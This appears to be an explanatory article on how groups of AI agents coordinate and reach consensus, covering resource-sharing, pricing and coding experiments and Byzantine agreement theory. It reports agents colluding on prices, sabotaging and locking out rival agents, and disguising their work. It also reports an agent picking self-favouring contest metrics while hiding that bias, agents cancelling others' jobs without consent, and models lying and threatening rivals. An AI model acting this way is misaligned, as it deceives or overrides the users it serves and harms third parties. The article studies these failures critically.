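# How groups of AI agents reach decisions: consensus, deliberation, reputation and guardrails

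## Groups of AI agents and the decisions they face

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a common task, or that deal with one another on behalf of different people. Most such agents today use a large language model, a program that has learned from a great mass of text to continue or answer the text it is given. The model alone can only answer, but an agent runs it in a loop with tools and some memory, so it can also search the web, edit a file or run a program, then read the result and pick its next step. Several agents on one task run into problems familiar from committees, firms and markets. Somebody has to divide the work, settle disagreements, judge which members to rely on, and stop those that do damage.

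Engineers often use a shorter definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in its June 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system*. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe this loop formally in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Their agent has four parts: a language model for reasoning, a set of actions it can take through its tools, a memory, and a decision function π that maps the history to the next action. At step t, the agent takes the action $a_t = \pi(h_t)$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the agent adds both to its history, which becomes $h_{t+1}$.

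An agent that has to repair a program, for example, starts with only the task in its history. It searches the code for the word "pandas", gets back five files, and chooses its next action after reading the task, the search and the result together. Apart from some randomness, that choice depends on the model and the text in front of the agent, which explains much of what is odd about groups of agents.

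### Who gives the orders, and on whose behalf

Each agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Groups differ in whether one agent directs the others and whether all the agents have the same principal.

In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator (an agent or a program) assigns work to subordinate agents and collects their results. Anthropic built its research tool this way. A lead agent reads the user's question, saves a plan to memory and creates subagents, giving each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its part of the task. The subagents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more information, and another agent adds the citations. In the 2025 version, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, so the lead agent had to resolve any conflicts between their reports. The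 lead agent makes the group's decision, using more material than it could have gathered alone.

Peer agents deal with one another without any of them in charge, though they may share an owner. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first design at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Agents of equal rank checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated their status. Cursor later split the roles into planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge agent that decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of its programming tool, describes an intermediate form, in which teams have a lead agent but teammates can pick up tasks unprompted, message one another and challenge one another's findings.

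When peer agents have different principals, no common owner can tell one of them to step back. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two assistants that try to book the same accommodation for the same date for different users. One user cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants can bid against each other through the agent that handles the booking, or one can yield in return for virtual currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user.

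Kim and colleagues classify groups only by how their agents communicate. Centralised groups route everything through an orchestrator, decentralised groups exchange messages between peers, hybrid groups do both, and in independent groups the agents work separately until a program combines their outputs. This scheme is sensible for measuring performance, but it leaves out who owns the agents. Two assistants bargaining over a room can communicate in the same way as two repairing one company's website, but only the second pair can appeal to a shared boss.

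According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools, sending a well-defined request and getting back a result. They struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with goals of their own and no clear hierarchy.

### How agents communicate

Direct messages go from one agent to another. In a Claude Code team, each member has a mailbox, a file where the software writes messages addressed to that member.

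A shared board is a forum or list that every member can read and post to. The Anthropic manual describes a task list that marks each item as pending, in progress or completed, with a lock that prevents two teammates from claiming the same item at once.

Agents can pass information through shared files, since an agent that opens a document or a piece of code sees what others have done to it. Programmers add a formal step called a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the main version.

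The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol connects agents from different makers. An agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to the agent without a human in between (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

### Why the matter became practical in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, and many of those that existed ran in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. But by January 2026, Cursor was running hundreds of agents at once on a single codebase. The company's explanation, reported by Fortune (2026), was that people had tried swarms of agents for a couple of years, but models had become smarter and now stayed coherent for much longer.

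Over the same months, agents gained a common protocol for communicating with each other. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which looks after open software projects, on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. The first stable version was frozen on 12 March 2026, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that it made almost every guide from 2025 wrong in its details. By August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organisations. Huawei's phone assistant uses the protocol to hand long tasks to agents inside apps, and shopping agents use it to deal with merchants' agents over products, prices and orders.

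Groups of AI agents are not yet a mature technology. Anthropic's team feature is experimental and off by default. Groups are also expensive to run, and Anthropic said in 2025 that they use about fifteen times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat.

### How agents differ from people in a group

Rules for human groups are based on the assumptions that the members can be counted, that they remember past meetings, that they have separate minds, and that a name refers to the same person from one day to the next. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI agents.

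Anyone who holds an agent's files can copy it. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of instances. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish copying only the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copying the weights with the standing instructions, and copying the agent's whole conversation so far. A count of agents therefore means little until someone has decided what counts as one agent. A copy also doesn't inherit the right to act. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that outlive any one model, notes that two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, yet only the authorised successor may resume as the sole continuation. The identity of that successor has to be recorded outside the agents.

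Agents may also forget between sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares a long job to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) only delays the problem. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* notes that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance declines well before it does. The usual remedy is for one session to leave structured notes for the next. Later sessions can then use only what somebody wrote down and passed on, including any record that an agent once broke a rule.

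Anthropic observes that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it, and the text they have in view. Agents that are alike in all three behave alike. In a same-model group, where every agent runs on the same underlying model, the agents' errors tend to coincide.

Finally, an owner can replace an agent but keep its name. Arbel and colleagues liken this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. An agent may receive new model weights, edited instructions and a fresh conversation, and it is hard to say at what point it becomes a different agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats such replacement as legitimate, provided that the memory and authority carry over. That seems right from the owner's side. Outsiders have more reason to worry, because they may be relying on the old model's good conduct, and the paper does not claim that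 models are interchangeable in quality or personality. A card that lists an agent's abilities and address might not reveal the switch.

These facts make it hard even to identify who took an action. Arbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, consults agents from several other companies, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. The article distinguishes two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification, which is the easier task but still difficult, ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved.

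### A disputed software change

Suppose five agents maintain a company's internal website. One opens a pull request that makes pages load faster by storing each user's access rights for ten minutes instead of looking them up on every request. The existing tests pass. A second agent objects that an employee who loses access could keep reading confidential pages for up to ten minutes. Two others approve the change, and the fifth has not looked at it.

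Coordination means fitting the members' work together, which doesn't require a vote. Here it means that someone reviews the code that handles access and nobody rewrites the same file in the meantime.

In deliberation, members exchange reasons and evidence before they decide, and they may change their minds. For example, the objecting agent might post a short test that removes a user's rights and then requests a page as that user. The two approving agents can run the test and reconsider.

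A decision rule is the procedure that turns the members' answers or votes into one group decision. Suppose the author has no vote and nobody has changed position, so two reviewers approve, one objects and one stays silent. Under a simple majority of the votes cast, the change passes two to one. With the same opinions, it fails under a rule that requires three approvals from the four reviewers, or one that lets any reviewer block a change on security grounds.

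Reputation is a shared record or score of an agent's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat it. If most of the objecting agent's recorded warnings turned out to be right, the others have a reason to reconsider before dismissing its objection. That reason is weaker if the owner has since replaced the model running under that agent's name.

A guardrail is a rule or mechanism that limits what an agent may do. It can be built into the model, placed around the agent, or applied where agents interact. Some guardrails apply regardless of how the agents vote. For example, the code store could refuse any merge by the change's own author, or block any change to access rights until a human approves it. Claude Code lets an owner attach a script that runs when a teammate marks a task as complete and can block the completion.

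Companies already use most of these parts. Anthropic has had agents talk on a shared forum and submit pull requests. In a separate project, its agents reviewed one another's findings before an arbiter agent made the final decision.

### Questions of fact, of judgement and of interest

The disputed change raises more than one sort of question, and what the agents' agreement is worth depends on the sort.

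A test can show whether a removed employee can still open a page. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification, in which a task is "disjunctive" if the group succeeds once one member finds a valid solution and the rest recognise it as valid. One agent with a working test should then outweigh any number of agents without one. But a group can still fail by passing over a right answer that one of its members has found. Tests can also miss errors they weren't written to catch, and the change in the example passed every existing test because none of them tried a removed user. In Steiner's "conjunctive" tasks, the result is only as good as the worst contribution, $Y = \min_i y_i$, as when a release passes through several agents in turn and one mistake spoils it.

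Whether faster pages justify more complicated code is a question of judgement. Some answers are better supported than others, but no test can show which is right. Anthropic had to handle both questions of judgement and questions with clear answers when it graded its research tool. A grader could check for a clear answer, such as which drug companies have the three largest research budgets, but had to assess free-form reports against criteria such as completeness and the quality of sources. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) separates subjective tasks, in which agents typically drift towards the majority's opinion, from objective ones, in which the same drift can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

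Now suppose two companies share the code. One has customers who complain about slow pages, and the other stores medical records and would be harmed by any leak. Their agents could agree on every fact and still recommend opposite things, because each faithfully serves its principal, the company it works for. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own principal does not remove this conflict of interest. An agreement between these agents is a bargain that shows what both sides would accept, which may differ from what is true or best for the users. In some settings the agreement itself is harmful, as when sellers who are supposed to compete cooperate instead. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for cooperation that nobody outside the group wants.

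Results from experiments on agents that vote on exam questions therefore apply poorly to agents that divide a budget. Real disputes also mix these kinds, and an agent whose principal stands to gain has a motive to present its interest as a technical finding. The medical company's agent might report that the ten-minute delay is "unsafe", which partly describes the code and partly reflects how much risk its principal will accept.

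## How language-model agents coordinate without a decision procedure

In many groups, each agent looks at what the others have posted or changed and chooses its own next step. Whether these steps fit together depends largely on each agent's goals, so it helps to distinguish coordination, cooperation and collusion.

Agents can coordinate, meaning fit their actions to one another's, without any of them giving anything up. For example, once two agents have split a set of files between them, neither gains by breaking the arrangement alone, so a simple convention is often enough to maintain it.

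An agent cooperates when it gives something up to benefit others. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes this personal sacrifice as the usual difficulty in sustaining a greater good. A fisherman who limits his catch helps the stock recover, but he would do better by overfishing while everyone else held back. A convention that everybody understands can fail here, because each member has a reason to break it.

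Collusion is coordination against the interests of a third party. It can involve real cooperation, since a cartel member that declines to undercut its rivals gives up profit for their sake. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, in incidents disclosed in August 2026, agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated through channels nobody had intended for that purpose.

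### Searching for software flaws

Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, all on its own Claude models. In the experiment whose results seem most favorable to teamwork, 45 agents searched for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the same prompt, and all could post to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also had agents work alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

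With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the coordinating agents also used more tokens (27 million against 6.5 million). They used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents, so they found about three times as many flaws per token. They also searched more widely. Roughly half of the flaws they found lay outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look, and within those directories Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents may still have a modest advantage there (roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, if all their tokens are counted against the core flaws), but a single comparison in which the independent agents found only 21 flaws is too little evidence to tell.

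The experiment therefore gave the team a forum, a bigger budget and the freedom to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. That freedom accounts for a large part of the difference. A cleaner test would give 45 agents the same freedom and budget but no forum.

Talking may still have been useful. The agents in the team built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, and running both would probably find more than either alone. A reader's summary of Anthropic's charts, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that with a second model, Opus 4.8, the team found 41 flaws and the independent agents found 14, with three in common. Anderson adds that separate agents can each find a flaw within one piece of code, whereas a real attack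 may depend on connecting findings from several places, so a flaw count could understate what coordination contributes.

### Building a game together

In the flaw search, an agent that misses something does not spoil anyone else's work, but in a large software project one agent's mistake can, because each part relies on others that keep changing. To test this, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for a web browser. Each group had a forum and a shared code store and ran for 12 hours. Some groups were told only in general terms to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a "CEO" whose assignments everyone was to follow.

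The games were bad under all three arrangements, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. The CEO made little difference, but this may reflect the design of the experiment more than the effect of hierarchy. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's experiments, argues that this CEO existed only as text in a prompt. It lacked a boss's powers to cancel work, control a budget or keep an authoritative task list.

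Anthropic measured how well the agents worked together in two ways. One was the fraction of pull requests that entered the main version. The other was code sharing, which for a single file is the proportion that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score averages this over its files, giving more weight to files in which it wrote more of the code. If $o_{if}$ is the share of file $f$ that agent $i$ wrote, the score is

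$$S_i = \frac{\sum_f o_{if}\,(1 - o_{if})}{\sum_f o_{if}}.$$

An agent that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5. One that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores only $0.09/1.1 \approx 0.08$, so small edits to other agents' files don't make an agent that works mostly alone look collaborative.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. Their agents worked on the same files, made conflicting changes and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. Judging by merged work alone would therefore overstate how well the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents worked together.

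### Sharing something that can run out

Researchers were testing how language models manage shared resources well before such agents were common. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. Other versions use grazing land or clean river water instead of fish.

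The largest sustainable catch is the most that the group can take without leaving less for next month. With stock $h$ and growth factor $g$, it is

$$f = \max\{x : g(h - x) \ge h\}.$$

For a full lake whose fish double each month, this comes to 50 tons, or ten per agent. If each agent takes 12 instead, the fish run out in the third month. The first month's catch leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40, less than the 60 tons the agents want in the third month.

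Most of the fifteen models tested exhausted the shared resource, often in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Communication between agents reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

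Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to most models not working out how their catch would affect the group over time. Their evidence is that agents did significantly better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which tells each agent that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. Because the prompt gives agents that amount, they don't have to calculate it, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had become more willing to make sacrifices.

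The same problem appeared in 2026 in a more practical setting. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs accepted, but all of them would have done better if they had all made requests less often. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but expects its success to depend on the agents' prompts and the model's tendency to collaborate.

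A group can also waste a resource when using it would require no sacrifice from anyone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to resource A or resource B, after a shared record showed that A had started working again. A could complete six jobs and B two. In all 24 runs of one condition with a Haiku model, every agent chose A, so the group completed six jobs and left B idle. A single agent that switched to B would have been certain to complete its job, compared with a six-in-nine chance at A. But the agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so they had no way to tell which of them should switch. If each agent had independently chosen at random, with a 75% chance of picking A, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

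### Setting prices

Agents that compete for customers ought to avoid some kinds of coordination. In a Bertrand game, several sellers offer the same good and buyers go to the cheapest. Sellers with the same costs should undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Anthropic ran such games with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price.

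When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The agreed price floors plainly are, but the evidence for silent collusion is weaker. Sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices under fierce competition, so the case for collusion depends on how far the matched price stood above the wholesale price, which Anthropic does not report. The experiment does show that closing the private channel won't stop agents from following one another's prices, because a market has to publish prices for buyers and other sellers can read them too.

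Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also observed collusion-like coordination among agents competing over resources or market share. It appeared across repeated trials, although the agents were not told to collude. Safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent it, as one would expect if no single message or price is improper on its own.

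### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

People often want different things from the same resource but could reach a decent compromise, which puts them somewhere between colleagues with one goal and rivals in a market. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 such scenarios in four settings for *Worse Together*. Researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Developers compete to merge fixes before a release deadline. Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, where fitting one in means moving somebody else. Groups of friends or travellers place a joint food order or book somewhere to stay.

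Each scenario compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The table gives results for two Claude models, and its team results come from teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic rows are percentages of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

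| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, patient gives all facts in one call | 83.3 | 71.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| Clinic, facts arrive over several calls | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. In the computing-budget task, teams that could not talk did far worse still, reaching 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

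The coordinator has an advantage because it receives every request in one place and has no rival to persuade. The score also measures the benefit to the group, which an agent loyal to one user has no duty to maximise. Some shortfall is therefore expected when agents represent separate users, but many of the failures helped nobody. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished. In the merge queue, their order matched the order of value for only 19 to 49% of the pairs of fixes they merged, compared with 97 to 100% for the coordinator.

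The group orders failed because the agent placing the order often didn't have the special request in view. It had almost always been sent the request (in 94 to 99% of cases), but had it in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams kept the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without the check. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order barely helped (47.4%).

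Adding messaging did not reliably help either. At the clinic, where agents could already leave notes on a patient's record, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it. Better instructions made a much bigger difference. When the Opus 5 team was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, its success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. This shows how much of the team's original gap with the coordinator came from missing procedure. It does not prove that teams are better, because the coordinator did not receive those instructions.

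Some teams scored well by behaving badly. In the computing-budget setting, agents on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it, because somebody had at least moved the budget to more valuable work. A researcher who woke up to find a job cancelled by a stranger's agent would hardly call that coordination. (A Claude model judged whether consent had been given, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.)

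### Incompatible instructions

The harshest of Anthropic's experiments allowed no compromise. Anthropic told three agents running on the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Each episode ran for four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

Every model tested quickly assumed the others were saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return. The agents shut down one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised their own work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one refused to go on; truce, in which all of them agreed to a resolution; and conflicts that were never settled.

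Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* ranks Sonnet 5 second in reaching truces, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then undone the lockout, so the 98% includes episodes that were not peaceful throughout.

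Many truces went well. The agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents held a contest, measuring how fast the program ran in each language and keeping the fastest version. The agent working in Rust proposed criteria that looked neutral but that it expected to win on, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to appear to be picking metrics that favoured it. The other two agents then gave up the task their users had set.

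*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* calls this a failure of delegation, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for under a deal none of them had approved. A single program was never going to satisfy all three, but that doesn't give the agents the right to choose who loses. An agent that stops and asks leaves that choice with the users. In terms of the earlier distinction, the Go and TypeScript agents cooperated, but their principals didn't get what they had asked for.

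The figures are weak evidence of how often such fights happen in practice. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but it deliberately assigned the conflicting tasks. The agents also had administrator rights that let them lock one another out. According to the commentary, these conditions rarely coincide in normal use.

### Whether more capable models coordinate better

A fair amount of evidence suggests that larger and newer models coordinate better. In GovSim, only the larger models ever kept the shared resource from running out. Newer Claude models merged far more of their work than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 settled almost every conflict by truce. Newer models were also less gullible in Anthropic's tests, and the strongest models were best at pooling facts that only some agents had.

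But a stronger model may do better in a group because it is better at the task. Comparing a team with a single agent on the same model is a better way to isolate coordination, and it shows a much less clear advantage for stronger models. When facts arrived piecemeal at the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol was the best of five models as a lone coordinator, with 92.6% success, but its team reached only 56.9%, the largest drop of the five. Qwen3.8-max was weaker as a lone coordinator, but its team lost only about eight points and reached 67.9%. With the computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved nearly half of what a lone coordinator did on the same model, and Sonnet 5 teams somewhat over a third, a small advantage for the stronger model.

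Anthropic's own comparisons also show that more capable models don't always coordinate better. Mythos Preview merged its work mainly by staying out of other agents' files, while Sonnet 5 managed to share them. The Mythos models were also often quick to lock their rivals out before making peace with them. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner because they are also better at using it.

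Teams can become less useful as agents become more capable, even when the agents cooperate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in the title of *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, and their 2025 study found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. If one agent can do the whole job, dividing it adds handovers without adding much skill. This matters least for work like the flaw search, because it splits into many parts that agents can pursue at once.

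Training probably explains part of what looks like an effect of capability. Anthropic's published results don't settle whether Mythos 5's better coordination is emergent or the product of deliberate training, a question raised in a LessWrong post introducing the results. Some evidence suggests that training can push in either direction. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, it began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

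## What it means for agents to reach consensus

Writers on multi-agent systems use "consensus" to mean at least four things. Computer scientists mean that several machines settle on one value even if some are faulty. People who study opinion mean that the members of a group have come to hold similar views. In a committee, consensus means that enough members support the same option to meet a preset threshold. The word can also mean that a population has come to share a convention, such as a name for something, without anyone deciding on it.

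The agents that maintain the company website can have any one of these without the others. A two-to-one vote can pass the change to access rights while the objector remains opposed. If all four reviewers come to think the change is unsafe but none votes, their opinions have converged but the group has not made a decision. Four servers that store the code can agree on which version is current while one of them malfunctions, whatever the agents think of that version. If every agent has picked up the habit of starting its task names with the date, the group has a convention without having voted on it.

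### Agreement among machines when some of them lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, posed the computer scientists' version as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who have to reach a common decision. The core of the problem is a single order that a commander sends to his lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
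- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Traitors may do anything, including telling different members different things. Engineers call such an unrestricted failure a Byzantine fault. Without unforgeable signatures, a group of $n$ members can tolerate $f$ Byzantine faults only if $n \ge 3f + 1$.

Three generals cannot guarantee consensus if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must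 retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, which breaks the first condition.

With four generals, each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows of. If a loyal commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies about it, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and both attack. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders faithfully, so they end up with the same three orders, whatever he sent, and do the same thing (retreating if there is no majority).

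The bound for larger groups follows from the case of three. If nine generals could tolerate three traitors, then three generals could tolerate one by each simulating three of the nine, which is impossible. Five agents can therefore tolerate only one Byzantine member, and tolerating two requires seven agents.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. If a commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants discover it when they compare them. Three generals can then withstand one traitor, as long as both lieutenants apply the same rule to conflicting orders.

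### Why the guarantee does not carry over to language models

The theorem guarantees that loyal members settle on the same value, but that value can be wrong. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device can supply meaningless readings, and that their solution only ensures that all the working processors use the same reading. "Loyal" in the theorem means following the procedure, so a loyal member can still be mistaken. If four copies of one model misread the access code in the same way, all four still count as loyal and can agree to merge the flaw without violating either condition.

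Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from imposing a bad plan, so they suggested a majority vote. Traitors could then change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, and the paper argues that neither plan could be called bad in that case. This is reasonable for a judgement such as whether to attack, but not for a factual question such as whether a removed employee can still open a page, where one side is wrong even if the reviewers are evenly split.

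The theorem also assumes that loyal members carry out a suitable procedure exactly. An agent prompted to help reach agreement does something much looser. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a starting number between 0 and 50, and allowed the group fifty rounds to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no preference about which number won, and in the basic experiment of 600 runs none of them was malicious. Only 41.6% of these runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% with the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. In most failed runs, the group ran out of time without agreeing. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

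Ordinary code can supply some of the missing procedure. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In one set of ten runs, they added two liars, well within the classical bound, and the honest agents agreed only once. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest numbers from the list before each honest agent saw it, the agents agreed in all ten runs. A similar filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% even without liars, so the honest agents' own erratic choices were part of the problem. But these liars pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. A liar that proposed plausible middling numbers might get past it, and opinions about a piece of code have no highest or lowest value to remove.

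Stronger models may well agree more reliably than these, but a designer who wants the classical guarantee still has to implement the procedure in code, because the theorem covers only members that follow the procedure.

### Agreement that lasts more than one round

In classical consensus software, a value stays accepted once a majority of machines has accepted it, but AI agents may change their answers when asked again, especially after reading other agents' reasoning. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, the solutions of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Llama changed its answer to 64 of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer after seeing Llama's solutions.

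Their remedy is to require agreement to last. An answer is stable once at least α agents have given it, or an equivalent answer, in each of β consecutive rounds. If $c_k(s)$ is the number of agents that give answer $s$ in round $k$, the group can stop after round $r$ when

$$c_k(s) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for } k = r-\beta+1, \dots, r.$$

In the Aegean system, a leader sends out the task, waits for solutions from a majority of the agents, and sends the set to everyone. Each agent revises its answer in light of the others' reasoning and sends it back. A program counts how many rounds in a row the same answer has had α supporters, restarting at one if a different answer takes over. When the count reaches β, the leader returns the answer and the system cancels any work still in progress.

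Suppose three agents with α = β = 2 are solving a problem whose correct answer is 13. They first answer 17, 17 and 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would return 17. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, which gives 13 a count of one. If 13 keeps two supporters in the next round, the group stops and returns 13.

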